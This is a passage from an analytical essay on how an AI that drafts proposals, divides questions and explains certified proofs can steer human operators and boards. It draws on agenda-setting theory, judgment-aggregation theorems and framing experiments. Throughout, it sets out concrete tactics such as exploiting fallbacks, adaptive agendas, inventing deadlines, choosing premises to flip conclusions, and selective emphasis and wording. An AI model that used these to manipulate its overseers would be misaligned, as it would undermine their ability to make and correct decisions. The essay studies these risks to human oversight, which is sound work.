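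A change in Oregon law gave a better comparison because it didn't rely on comparing one district with another. Before the change, the fallback if voters rejected a district's budget was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let a district whose budget was rejected spend at least as much as in the previous year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, compared the two periods and found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is what the model predicts, though other things may also have changed in Oregon in those years.

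Not every sole proposer takes all it can. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, a study by Romer, Rosenthal and Munley of 544 New York districts in 1975–76, found that proposals in large districts were closer to what officials seeking the biggest possible budget would choose, while those in small districts were closer to what the median voter wanted. How much a proposer uses the power described in the model depends on its aims.

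None of these studies involved an AI. The direction of the effect should carry over, because the argument requires only a sole proposer who wants more and an approver who compares each proposal with the fallback. The size of the effect may differ, because a school budget is a single figure that voters can compare with last year's, while an AI's plan may be much harder to judge. An AI might also be better at predicting what its operator will accept than Oregon's officials were at predicting what voters would accept.

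### When the proposer can come back

An AI that can revise its plan after each decision may gain much more influence if it faces a committee. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses a process with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the agenda setter proposes a replacement for the current plan, and a majority accepts or rejects it. The plan that stands after the last round takes effect.

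The paper's main example has four options, and we can set it in the grid operator's boardroom. The AI prefers Plan 3, then Plan 2, then Plan 1, then the current plan. Three board members, responsible for finance, safety and operations, rank the options as follows.

| Option | Finance | Safety | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Plan 1 | 4th | 2nd | 1st |
| Plan 2 | 3rd | 1st | 4th |
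| Plan 3 | 2nd | 4th | 3rd |

Suppose the members never look ahead. The safety and operations members vote to replace the current plan with Plan 1. Finance and safety then vote to replace Plan 1 with Plan 2, and finance and operations vote to replace Plan 2 with Plan 3. A majority has approved every step, yet all three members like Plan 3 less than the plan they started with.

Political scientists had known since the 1970s that a setter could exploit short-sighted voters like this. They expected voters who look ahead to do better. That is true when the setter fixes the list of proposals in advance, because the AI can then get only Plan 2. Ali and colleagues show that looking ahead no longer protects voters when the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the last vote. If the current plan survived until the final round, the AI would propose Plan 1, and safety and operations would vote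 for it. The members therefore know that they can't keep the current plan. Working backwards through three rounds, they find that accepting Plan 1 at the start leads to Plan 3, while rejecting it leads to Plan 2. Finance and operations both prefer Plan 3 to Plan 2, so they vote for Plan 1.

Given enough rounds, the setter gets its favourite outcome from every starting point if and only if the problem is "manipulable", meaning that for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when the options differ along three or more independent dimensions and each voter wants an outcome as close as possible to their own ideal. It also holds when the setter can hand out money or favours, and three rounds are then enough under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. A setter can therefore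 gain by adding issues to a simple decision, even issues that everyone regards as settled.

The theorem assumes that voters know one another's preferences and reason perfectly, and it doesn't apply to every kind of approval. In the example with ten regions, extra rounds would not get the AI beyond seven, because no further change would please both sides. More generally, a single person with a veto and consistent preferences would never agree to leave their favourite option, a guarantee that a committee can lose. With one such person, the problem is therefore manipulable only if that person and the AI have the same favourite.

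But that person's preferences have to be consistent. Suppose a single operator judges plans by cost, safety and ease of operation, and accepts any change that improves two of the three. If the columns of the table give each plan's rank on those criteria, the operator will accept Plan 1, Plan 2 and Plan 3 in turn and end up with a plan that is worse than the original on all three. The operator would see this by comparing the latest plan with the original as well as with the previous one.

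An agenda setter cannot lead a committee round in this way if one option beats every other in a two-way vote, since that option wins under any agenda. Anesi and Yu (2025) argue in *No Way Out* that the same condition exposes the committee to another kind of influence. In their model, the committee chooses a policy in each period and learns about a policy only by trying it. In their simplest example, the committee would choose policy 2 first and then policy 1 twice if left alone. Suppose an interest group that favours policy 1 forces it through in the first period. Policy 2 still beats every other untried policy, so the committee must choose either 1 or 2 next. If it chooses 2, it has tried each policy once, as it would have without the group, and goes on to choose 1. Either way, the group gets its policy in at least two of the three periods.

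Forcing a trial may backfire when an agenda setter can steer the committee. In another of the paper's examples, the committee chooses the group's favourite only in the period when the group forces it. Without the forced trial, the committee would have chosen it in every period from the second onwards. The paper's conclusion that no such committee is safe from both kinds of influence is correct under its definitions, but the second kind can be mild because the theorem counts the forced trial in the total. The trial may only bring forward a choice that the committee would have made later.

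Anesi and Yu also cite an earlier proof that, under a mild condition, forcing a choice can't backfire with an individual decision maker either. An AI might therefore benefit from asking its operator for a short pilot of the plan it prefers. A pilot seems easy to approve, and under these assumptions it never reduces how many times the operator will have used that plan.

### The right to amend, to ask again and to wait

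Defenders of human approval can reply that real operators aren't limited to accepting or rejecting what the AI proposes. They can change a plan (from seven regions to four, for example), ask for another or put off the decision. This is a good reply to the setter model, because Romer and Rosenthal trace the setter's power to "barriers to entry" that stop others from formulating alternatives.

The right to amend the AI's proposals helps an operator less if they don't know what to write instead. Suppose the AI has proposed three properties that only controller A has. The operator distrusts the list and replaces one property with a random choice from the other nine. A still wins every time, because it scores on the two remaining properties and B can score on at most one. If the operator replaces two of the three at random, A still has a 61% chance of being installed. To return to an even chance,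 the operator has to discard the whole list and draw three properties from all twelve, which means giving up the AI's help in choosing questions.

Asking for alternatives may not help either. If an operator requests a new set of three questions, and then another, A could win on all three sets without any question being repeated. The AI can build each of the first two sets from one property that only A has and two that A and B share, then build the third from the last two A-only properties and one that only B has. A wins by three to two, three to two and two to one. The three remaining properties all belong to B alone, but the operator would have to request a fourth set to see them. Alternatives from a competing proposer would be harder for the AI to control.

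With plans, the operator often has a clearer idea of what to ask for, and can request "four regions instead of seven" without being able to design either version. But a proof that the seven-region plan is safe may not cover a four-region plan. If only the AI can design the new plan and prove it safe, it can fail to do so, and the operator won't know whether a safe four-region plan exists. Christiano's questioner had the same problem with a silent genie. An operator who can't produce comparable plans can use the right to amend only if somebody else can complete and check the amended plan, or if the AI must prove the amendment impossible before declining it. Such a proof may be much harder to find than the plan.

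An operator with no skill in design can still get a better plan by rejecting proposals and waiting. The AI would rather have four regions than one, so if it believes that the operator will reject anything above four, its best proposal is four. The operator loses nothing by rejecting seven, which is no better for them than the fallback of one. Rejecting five is harder because five is better than one, and an AI that expects the operator to give in will keep proposing more than four. The operator also needs to know that four is possible, since someone who has only seen a plan for seven may think that any plan requires seven.

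Time pressure weakens all of these rights. Ali and colleagues compare their fixed number of rounds with a process that has no final round. Without a final round, the AI in the boardroom example gets nothing better than Plan 1. The members know that moving to Plan 2 would lead to Plan 3, which a majority likes less than Plan 1, so they stay with Plan 1. A setter therefore does better with a deadline, and the researchers suggest that it may invent a crisis to create one. An operator could reasonably ask who set a deadline and what would happen if it passed.

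Waiting also requires a fallback that people can live with, and the Oregon safety net is the best evidence that improving the fallback helps. The grid operator would have to keep the old control rooms staffed and working, which costs money every year and looks wasteful as long as the AI's plans are good.

Each approval can also change the next fallback. Once the controller runs seven regions, it will keep running seven unless somebody proposes a change and the operator accepts it. The AI has no reason to propose going back to four, just as Romer and Rosenthal's setter never proposes less than the fallback, and the right to reject doesn't help the operator when there is no proposal. The operator could make the approval expire after a year, but that would restore the old arrangement only if the other six regions could still run without the controller. If they couldn't, the fallback after expiry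 would be worse for the operator than the original arrangement, in which the controller ran one region, and the AI could ask for more than seven.

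## Dividing a problem into parts

Nobody can prove that a controller will keep a country supplied with electricity next winter. An AI might prove that the software never opens two particular switches at once, or that the frequency recovers from every fault in a certain mathematical model. People would still have to judge whether the model fits the real grid and how cold the winter will be. To use certificates on such a question, somebody has to divide it into parts and plan how to combine the answers. If an AI does this, it can choose among many divisions, and its choice may change what people conclude even if their beliefs stay the same.

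### The central bank

In *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, Dietrich (2016) describes a central bank whose board decides by majority vote. The chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, perhaps because he wants higher interest rates, but he knows that most members disagree. So he takes that question off the agenda and has the board vote separately on whether GDP will grow and whether growth implies inflation.

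| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | **Majority** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices will rise | Yes | No | No | **No** |
| GDP will grow | Yes | No | Yes | **Yes** |
| Growth implies inflation | Yes | Yes | No | **Yes** |

Member 2 thinks that growth would push prices up but doesn't expect any growth. Member 3 expects growth without inflation. In a direct vote, the claim that prices will rise would lose by two to one. But each of the chair's questions passes by two to one, and together the answers entail that prices will rise, even though every member has answered honestly and consistently.

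The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described the same problem in courts in 1986, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. A panel of judges can vote on the verdict itself (the *conclusion-based procedure*), or vote on each legal requirement and derive the verdict from the results (the *premise-based procedure*). *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) traces both procedures to Kornhauser and Sager's work. A conclusion-based vote follows the majority's view of the verdict but gives no collective reasons for it. A premise-based vote does give reasons, and *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) notes that a group can set it up so that it always produces a complete and consistent set of answers. But somebody has to decide which propositions count as premises, and the bank's chair got his way by making that decision.

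### What a certificate changes

Suppose an AI prepares the board's agenda and can prove that growth implies inflation. If all three members accept this as a fact about the economy, the paradox disappears. Member 3, who expected growth without inflation, must now either expect inflation, in which case a majority expects both, or stop expecting growth, in which case a majority expects neither. Whatever else the members believe, everyone who expects growth must also expect inflation, so a majority for growth guarantees a majority for inflation.

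But the AI can prove only that prices rise whenever GDP grows *in the bank's economic model*. Member 3 may accept that theorem but doubt that the model describes the real economy, in which case no member's beliefs about the economy change. If the AI then reports the implication as settled and asks the board to vote only on growth, the board votes two to one that GDP will grow and concludes that prices will rise, although two of its three members think they won't.

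The certificate makes the chair's manoeuvre easier in one respect. In the original example, the implication had to pass a vote, and member 3 could argue against it. Now the implication comes with a valid proof, so a member who objects may seem to be disputing mathematics. The real disagreement is about whether the model fits, and the AI can leave that question off the agenda. Even if the AI includes it, member 3 may lose the vote two to one, and the result will be the same.

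### Different questions with the same content

In Dietrich's theory, an *agenda* is a finite, unordered set of yes-or-no questions. Its *scope* includes every proposition that is settled by every complete and consistent set of answers. For example, if a board decides whether GDP will grow and whether prices will rise, it also settles whether both will happen and whether either will happen. Two agendas are *equivalent* if they have the same scope, which means they present the same decision problem in different words.

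The chair's agenda isn't equivalent to one that asks about growth and inflation directly. In logic, "growth implies inflation" is false only if there is growth without inflation. If the board had decided that GDP wouldn't grow, the implication would have been true automatically, and the board would have decided nothing about inflation. A rule that every agenda must settle the main question would therefore have prevented the chair from using this one.

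The chair could avoid this rule by replacing the implication with a slightly different claim, that either both growth and inflation will happen or neither will. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation*, uses the example of a cabinet deciding whether to spend more on education, but the method also works for the bank.

| | GDP will grow | Growth and inflation go together | What this implies about prices |
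|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | They will rise |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | They won't rise |
| Member 3 | Yes | No | They won't rise |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **They will rise** |

Any pair of answers to these two questions now settles whether prices will rise. The questions have exactly the same scope as separate questions about growth and inflation, but they lead the board to the opposite conclusion about inflation. An auditor who checked only whether the AI's division covered the whole problem would find nothing missing.

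### Dietrich's impossibility theorem

Majority voting is only one way to combine people's answers, so a board might look for a method that no one can exploit by choosing the agenda. Dietrich's 2016 theorem shows that few such methods exist. The theorem covers methods that accept any consistent and complete answers from the members and always return consistent and complete answers for the group. It adds two conditions.

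The first is *independence*, which means that the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question. Without it, an agenda setter could change the group's answer by adding or removing other questions.

The other condition is *implicit consensus preservation*. If every member's answers entail some proposition, the group's answers must entail it too, even if nobody asked about it. This can be hard to satisfy. Suppose the three members of the grid operator's board all believe a new controller will fail next winter, but for different reasons. Finance expects only a software fault, safety only a sensor fault and operations only a radio fault. If the AI has the board vote on each fault separately, the board rejects each one by two to one. Its answers then imply that none of these faults will occur, although every member is sure that one will.

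According to the theorem, the only methods that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the answers of one fixed member. The only exceptions are *tiny* agendas, which have at most two questions, and *nested* agendas, in which the propositions form a chain where each implies the next, such as "prices will rise by at most 1%", "by at most 2%" and "by at most 3%". On a nested agenda, each member of the bank's board has a point in the chain where their answers switch from no to yes. A majority vote on every question gives the answers of the member whose switching point is in the middle, so the result is always consistent. The proof that growth implies inflation also guaranteed a consistent result once the whole board accepted it, because it turned the questions about growth and inflation into a chain.

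The three faults help explain why other agendas fail. Dietrich shows that a method preserves every implicit consensus exactly when the group's full set of answers always matches some member's, though not always the same member's. If nobody is a dictator, each member must disagree with the group under some pattern of votes. Suppose the questions are logically unrelated, the method treats them all alike, and there are at least as many questions as members. An agenda setter can then include, for each member, a question whose votes follow the pattern on which that member loses, so that the group's full set of answers matches nobody's. The general proof covers many other cases, but this one includes majority voting on a long list of separate questions.

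Small agendas are less safe than the theorem's exceptions suggest. The chair's questions about growth and whether it goes with inflation form a tiny agenda, and majority voting with three members meets both conditions on it. He still reverses the board's view of inflation, because that view is neither unanimous nor an answer to a question on his agenda. A board needs a stronger condition to prevent every reversal, including those of views that its answers merely imply. Dietrich shows that for any agenda of two or more questions, only dictatorships and methods that always return the same answers meet this condition.

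The theorem shows that a board can't remove the problem altogether by adopting a better voting method. It doesn't measure how often an agenda setter can succeed. If the board's members largely agree, few divisions of a problem will change what they decide. In the 2006 paper, Dietrich suggests voting separately only on a set of premises and deriving everything else from them. This guarantees consistent results when the premises are logically independent, but it leaves the choice of premises to whoever writes the agenda.

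### How far a division can move the result

*Agenda Manipulation Under Doctrinal Paradox* (Miyashita, 2026) works out the most an agenda setter can achieve by choosing the premises. The paper's example is a criminal court, but the same pattern of beliefs fits the grid operator's board. Suppose a hospital will keep its power in a storm if the main line holds and a switch works, or if its own generator starts.

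| | Line holds | Switch works | Generator starts | Hospital keeps power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety | No | Yes | No | No |
| Operations | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The AI can put this problem to the board in at least four ways.

| Questions on the agenda | Votes for and against | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Will the hospital keep power? | 2–1 | Yes |
| Will the line hold? Will the switch work? Will the generator start? | 1–2, 2–1, 1–2 | No |
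| Will the line and the switch both work? Will the generator start? | 1–2, 1–2 | No |
| Will the line or the generator work? Will the switch or the generator work? | 2–1, 3–0 | Yes |

The bottom two agendas are the extreme cases. Any statement built from "and" and "or" can be rewritten as a series of "or" statements joined by "and", or as a series of "and" statements joined by "or". Miyashita proves that voting on the "or" statements gives the highest outcome of any division into premises, and voting on the "and" statements gives the lowest. The AI's choice of division therefore matters only when the board would accept the conclusion by voting on the "or" statements but reject it by voting on the "and" statements.

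A member who believes either part of an "or" statement will vote for the whole, so people who disagree about the reasons can add their votes together. Finance trusts the line and operations trusts the generator, so both vote for "the line or the generator will work", but separate questions would split their support. An AI that wants a yes should therefore combine alternatives into one question and split requirements into separate questions, and an AI that wants a no should do the reverse.

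Letting people give less definite answers can widen the range of possible verdicts. When Miyashita's judges can also partly accept or partly reject a claim, and the court takes the median answer, the four agendas produce four different verdicts, from complete acceptance to complete rejection.

The theorem assumes that members vote honestly, accept how the parts combine, and use the same voting rule for every question. It also assumes that more support for a claim never makes the group less likely to accept it. It doesn't allow parts to be combined using "not", so it doesn't directly cover the bank's claim that growth and inflation go together. Under these conditions, an agenda setter doesn't need to search every possible division, because the theorem identifies the best one for each purpose. An AI would only need to know which answer it wanted and how the problem was built.

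### The flying club

The best-known experiments on dividing a decision began with a flying club that had to decide how many aircraft to own and of which kinds. Two of its members, Levine and Plott, were researchers who had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier meetings had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members had strong, conflicting opinions about those. They were to make the final choice at a single meeting, by majority vote.

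A club can't compare every pair among a few hundred fleets, since 300 fleets would make 44,850 pairs. It has to vote on a series of broader questions that each eliminate some of the options, and the choice of questions can change the result. In an invented club of eleven members, four want only small planes, four want only large ones and three want a mixture. The eight who want a single size all accept the mixture as second best, so it would beat either alternative by seven to four. But if the chair first asks whether all the planes should be the same size, those eight vote yes, and the mixture loses by eight to three without facing either alternative directly.

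Many groups narrow their choices before a final vote. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977), also by Levine and Plott, describes how some use committee reports and parliamentary procedure, while others leave this to common consent or the chairman. Whoever decides how to narrow the choices may be able to get a popular option removed early, as the chair of the invented club did.

Levine and Plott also ran experiments on committees that eliminated options through a series of votes. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978), in *Communication and Agenda Influence*, write that these experiments leave little doubt that an agenda can strongly influence a committee's final choice. But the early experiments severely restricted conversation among members, and several theories predicted that more communication would weaken the agenda's influence. This could happen in the invented club. Suppose the members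 who want a mixture prefer small planes to large ones. If the club eliminates the mixture, small planes will win the final vote by seven to four. If the members who want large planes learn this by talking with the others, they have a reason to vote for the mixture in the first round, where it will then win by seven to four.

In a new experiment that encouraged discussion, Cohen and colleagues found that the agenda was still a predominant factor in the outcome. Discussion therefore doesn't reliably protect a committee from the agenda's influence, and it may never reveal the particular facts about other people's preferences that members need.

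Looking ahead doesn't reliably protect a committee either, as Ali and colleagues showed for a setter who can adapt each proposal to the last vote. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* reaches a similar conclusion for a setter who can use every type of agenda that ordinary parliamentary practice allows. Such a setter has more influence, even over people who look ahead, than one limited to the single type that earlier theorists had considered.

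These early studies involved no AI, and they don't show how often one could control a committee. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* claims only that controlling the agenda can be enough "within a range of circumstances", and adds that nobody yet knows the limits of that range. The mechanism should still work for an AI that can predict how people will vote, because it depends on the order in which a committee eliminates options, not on who wrote the agenda. Certificates would do little to prevent this, because even if an AI certified the cost and range of every fleet, the members would still have to decide whether to vote first on the size of the planes or on their number.

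### When one person decides

The effects described so far in this section depend on combining the answers of people who disagree, so they don't arise with a single operator whose beliefs are definite and consistent. For example, an operator who expects growth without inflation will express that view whether the AI asks about inflation directly or through premises. Such an operator is a dictator in the technical sense of Dietrich's theorem.

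But Dietrich assumes that each person's judgments don't depend on which questions are on the agenda, and acknowledges that agenda setters would have more ways to influence the result if this were false. Real operators are also not fully certain of many of their beliefs. If they turn each belief into a yes or no before combining them, dividing a problem can mislead one person as easily as a committee.

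Suppose a controller will get through the winter if ten conditions hold, and the operator considers each of them 90% likely. The AI asks about them one at a time. The operator says yes to each, since 90% is well above half, and concludes that the controller will get through. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. An operator who considered the ten conditions together would have thought that at least one would probably fail.

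The opposite error is also possible. If ten independent faults could each shut the controller down, and each has a 10% chance of occurring this winter, an operator who considers them separately will answer "probably not" ten times, even though the chance of at least one fault is about 65%. Miyashita's theorem covers both errors because its proof does not require more than one voter, so it also applies to one person who says yes to a claim whenever their degree of belief in it passes a fixed level.

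Multiplying the probabilities avoids this error but introduces others. Suppose the operator tends to call any condition that looks fairly safe "90% likely", whatever its size. If the AI divides the problem into three conditions, the product is 73%. With ten conditions it is 35%, and with twenty it is 12%. A consistent operator would give higher probabilities to smaller parts. Ten equally likely conditions would each need a rating of about 97% to give the same 73%, and it is hard to tell a 97% chance from a 90% chance by intuition. The AI could therefore lower the operator's estimate by dividing a problem more finely, or raise it by leaving the parts large.

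Multiplication is also correct only if the conditions are independent. If only a shared hidden defect can make the conditions fail, and it makes all ten fail together, the chance that all ten hold is 90%. If exactly one condition always fails, the chance is zero, even though each condition still has a 90% chance of holding. Ten separate answers of "90%" are compatible with any result between these two. An operator who gives the AI only those ten answers leaves it to choose the most important assumption, which is how the conditions depend on each other.

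### Certifying some of the premises

A certificate can settle a premise that was only probable, if the premise can be proved. Each time the AI certifies one of the ten conditions, the operator can replace that condition's 90% with 100% in the calculation, ignoring the small chance that the checker is faulty.

| Conditions certified | Conditions left to judgment | Chance that all ten hold |
|---|---|---|
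| 0 | 10 | 35% |
| 3 | 7 | 48% |
| 4 | 6 | 53% |
| 5 | 5 | 59% |
| 7 | 3 | 73% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% |

Certifying seven conditions roughly doubles the chance that the operator can assign to the conclusion, and it shows which three conditions still need attention. But an operator who sees seven certificates may feel more than 73% confident. Because the conditions are independent, proving seven of them does not make the other three more likely.

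The ten conditions will rarely be equally doubtful. Suppose nine of them each have a 99% chance of holding and the tenth, that the model fits the real grid, has a 38% chance. The chance that all ten hold is again about 35%. If the AI certifies the nine easy conditions, it can truthfully report that it has proved nine tenths of the list, but the overall chance rises only to 38%. It could also divide one of the proved conditions into twenty smaller ones, each with its own certificate, and report 28 proofs out of 29 without changing the overall chance. The conditions easiest to prove tend to be about software and mathematics, while those about weather, equipment and people remain uncertain. An honest AI could therefore unintentionally give the false impression that most of the doubt is gone.

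A low product can also mislead the operator. The ten conditions might be sufficient for the controller to get through the winter without all being necessary, in which case 35% is only a minimum for its chance of doing so. The controller might keep working after a radio link fails because it has another, and a different argument with fewer conditions might show that it is much safer. An AI that wants the operator to reject a controller could present a valid argument that includes unnecessary conditions, and let the operator take the low product as evidence that the controller is unreliable.

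### What dividing a problem is good for

Asking people for a single judgment on the whole problem often wastes what they know. Suppose the controller is safe only if two conditions hold. The operator's three board members judge both conditions, and each member is right about each condition 70% of the time, independently of the others.

| True state of the conditions | Board says "safe" after one vote on the whole | Board says "safe" after a vote on each condition |
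|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 49% | 61% |
| Only one holds | 11% | 17% |

Voting on each condition makes the board more likely to recognise a safe controller, because a member who is wrong about one condition can still vote correctly on the other. But it also makes the board more likely to approve an unsafe controller. *Binary Collective Choice with Multiple Premises* (2017) finds this trade-off whenever a conclusion requires all of its premises. In a court where conviction requires every premise, voting on the premises is better at avoiding false acquittals, and voting on the conclusion is better at avoiding false convictions. *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice* proves that on questions of this form, a vote on the premises gives a yes whenever a vote on the conclusion does.

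Whether to divide a question therefore depends partly on which mistake is worse. A board that most fears installing an unsafe controller has a reason to vote on safety as a whole, while one whose old controller is about to fail may worry more about rejecting a good replacement. An AI that chooses the method for a board also chooses which mistake the board is more likely to make, and it can usually give a reasonable argument for either choice.

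When answers are certified, dividing a question also separates what a proof can establish from what people have to judge, which a vote on the whole question can't do. Without this separation, the checker couldn't help with a question that involves the weather. Division also gives engineers a list of specific claims to test, so a staff member who knows a lot about switches but nothing about control theory can examine the claim about switches.

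The AI can also certify the step that combines the parts. The checker then confirms that the listed conditions entail the conclusion, and the proof fails if the AI leaves out a condition that its argument needs. The operator had no such protection when comparing two controllers on three properties, because no theorem connected them to the better choice. The AI still decides which valid argument to build. One argument for the same controller might rely on a mild winter and another on old switches. If the AI knows that the operator is optimistic about the weather, it can build the first.

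## Explaining certified results in ordinary language

Any argument the AI builds ends in a formal statement that few operators can read. Someone has to explain that statement in ordinary language, and the AI that wrote the proof is the obvious candidate. The operator usually reads only this explanation, which the checker does not verify.

### One theorem and six ways to report it

Suppose engineers have listed 600 faults that the grid should survive, and the AI proves this theorem about controller A:

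*In the engineers' model of the grid, controller A restores normal frequency within a minute after every fault on the list except the 30 in which two power lines fail at once. After each of those 30, it takes longer.*

If each fault is a test, A passes 570 tests and fails 30. The AI could report this in many ways.

| | Report that favours A | Report that counts against A |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent framing | "In the model, A passes 570 of the 600 tests: all except those in which two lines fail at once." | "In the model, A fails 30 of the 600 tests: all those in which two lines fail at once." |
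| Emphasis | "In the model, A recovers in time from every power station failure on the list." | "In the model, A recovers too slowly from every double line failure on the list." |
| Overclaiming | "A is 95% reliable." | "A can't cope with storms." |

Two reports of a theorem use *equivalent framing* if the operator can work out the whole theorem from either one. A perfectly consistent operator would make the same decision after reading either report, so if the wording changes the decision, the operator has made a mistake.

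With *emphasis*, both reports are true but the reader can't reconstruct the theorem from either. An operator who hears only about power stations has good reason to think better of A than one who hears only about power lines. The AI can therefore influence an operator who reasons perfectly well from what they have read. (If it leaves out whole theorems, this becomes selective disclosure, which the next section examines.)

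With *overclaiming*, the report doesn't follow from the theorem. A recovers in time from 95% of the faults on a list, but some faults are much more common than others. If half the faults in a stormy winter were double line failures, A would recover in time from only half of that winter's faults, even if the model were perfect. The claim about storms also goes too far, because the theorem covers how quickly the frequency recovers, not what happens to customers in the meantime.

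Overclaiming is the only one of these that an operator can expose by comparing the explanation with the formal statement, which contains nothing that corresponds to "reliable" or "storms". The operator could also ask the AI for a certified formal version of its explanation. The AI could supply one for each of the equivalent and emphatic reports, but for "95% reliable" it would have to add an assumption about how often each fault occurs, which the operator could then question.

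### Saved or lost

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published the standard demonstration of equivalent framing in 1981. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* describes the problem, in which the United States is preparing for a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Some participants choose between a programme that will save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Other participants choose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people will die. Under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. In the original study, 72% of the participants who read about lives saved chose the certain programme, compared with only 22% of those who read about deaths.

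Large recent studies find a smaller effect. A global survey during the COVID-19 pandemic randomly assigned people to one version or the other. The *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* reports that 66% chose the certain programme when the descriptions counted lives saved and 37% when they counted deaths, a gap of about 30 points instead of the original 50. The gap was 35 points in Austria and less than 19 in the Czech Republic.

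*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* reaches a similar estimate by other methods, with the two groups differing by about 0.60 standard deviations. A replication project that counted all its results, whatever they showed, also found 0.60. An analysis of the pandemic survey, with over 100,000 people in 49 countries, found 0.61 on a closely related scale. The 1981 percentages would give about 1.05 on that scale.

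Having seen the problem before may not reduce the effect much. In *Online panels in social science research*, about a quarter of the workers on one popular survey platform said they had seen it before. The researchers found no sign that earlier exposure changed the size of the effect, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

Some of the effect may come from people who don't regard the two descriptions as equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean at least 200. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) raise this doubt about their own version of the problem in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. A formal statement can help because it has to distinguish "exactly 200" from "at least 200", so an operator can consult it when the explanation is vague.

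Suppose a storm threatens 600 substations on the grid. In the model, controller A will keep exactly 200 of them running, while B has a one-third chance of keeping all 600 running and otherwise keeps none. If operators responded as people did in the global survey, 66% would choose A when the AI described what each controller saves, and 37% when it described what each loses. The AI could reverse the decisions of about 30 in every hundred operators by changing the wording, even though the certificates would be identical.

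That figure is probably too high for a real control room. The survey asked people about imaginary programmes with equal expected results, so they had little to go on except the wording. When one controller is clearly better, wording should matter less. The direction of the effect seems more likely to carry over than its size, since wording has swayed people the same way in many countries.

### Allowed or banned

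An AI can also use wording to influence the operator earlier, when it asks what the operator wants. For the same decision, it could ask "Should the controller be allowed to disconnect factories in an emergency?" or "Should the controller be banned from disconnecting factories in an emergency?" The operator's answer may then become one of the properties that the AI has to prove.

In an American survey experiment from the early 1940s, 54% of people said the country should forbid public speeches against democracy. Among those asked instead whether it should allow such speeches, 75% said no. Later experiments on other topics had mixed results, but people are on average more willing to refuse permission than to support a ban.

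Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues (2016), in *Positive vs. Negative*, tested whether this also happens on a voting advice website, where people have a reason to think about their answers. They worked with the builders of Kieskompas on its site for the 2014 municipal election in Utrecht, and wrote positive and negative versions of 16 of the site's 30 statements. For example, some users read that the most polluting cars "should be allowed in the city centre" and others that these cars "should be banned from the city centre". The site assigned users to versions at random, and the analysis covered 31,112 users.

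For the six statements with pairs such as "allow" and "ban", the negative wording led to slightly more favourable opinions of the statement's subject. The average rose from 3.03 to 3.08 on a five-point scale, equivalent to one user in twenty moving up by one point. The effect was 0.13, far below the 0.60 for the disease problem. For the ten statements where the negative version only added a word such as "not", the effect was just 0.05.

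The effect varies a lot around these averages. The researchers estimate that for 80% of statements of the "allow" and "ban" type, it lies between 0.59 points in one direction and 0.69 in the other. A proposer would therefore gain little by always choosing the negative wording, but might gain much more if it could predict the effect of each wording separately. An AI that has talked with many operators would have the data to try this.

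Holleman and colleagues measured answers, not the advice that followed from them, partly because it would have been unethical to give real voters a site with only negative or only positive statements. All the political parties had approved the experimental versions before the site opened, so each could have objected to a wording that hurt it. Their approval may have kept the effects small, but it didn't remove them.

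### What the heading draws attention to

A related experiment on the Utrecht site tested a very weak form of emphasis. In *Issue framing in online voting advice applications*, Kamoen, van de Pol and colleagues (2019) changed only the headings above 17 of the statements. Of the 27,404 respondents, some saw a heading associated with the right, such as "finance", some saw one associated with the left, such as "nature and environment", and others saw none.

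Van de Pol (2016), in his thesis *Voting wiser*, describes the result as statistically significant but modest, with people's opinions moving slightly towards the side the heading suggested. He argues that the statements themselves must have larger effects, because nobody can describe a political issue in one or two lines without framing it somehow. This is a reasonable inference from a small effect, but the experiment didn't test it.

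The AI could put the theorem about controller A under "Security of supply" or under "Storm damage". Both headings would be accurate, so an auditor would struggle to say which was correct. Leaving the heading out wouldn't solve the problem, because the theorem covers 600 faults and an explanation of a few sentences can name only some of them and has to include the rest in a total.

### What language models do to the texts they summarise

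None of these experiments involved an AI. Studies of language models as explainers have mostly compared the models' summaries with the original texts. This comparison can show how often the models change a message, but not whether the change affects anyone.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gave four models 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 reviews of electronic products to summarise. Another model classified each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases. For news, the rate was between 22% and 26%, depending on the model. For product reviews, it was about 15% for three models and 34.5% for Phi-3-mini. Without Phi-3-mini, the overall average would fall to 19%.

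Complete reversals were rare. In the news interviews, the models mostly turned neutral texts negative or negative texts neutral, and they almost never turned a positive text negative. In the product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. About 6% of summaries also resembled the first third of the original noticeably more than the middle third. An operator who reads a summary of a long list of certified results might therefore learn more about the results at the top, so whoever orders the list also has some influence over the summary.

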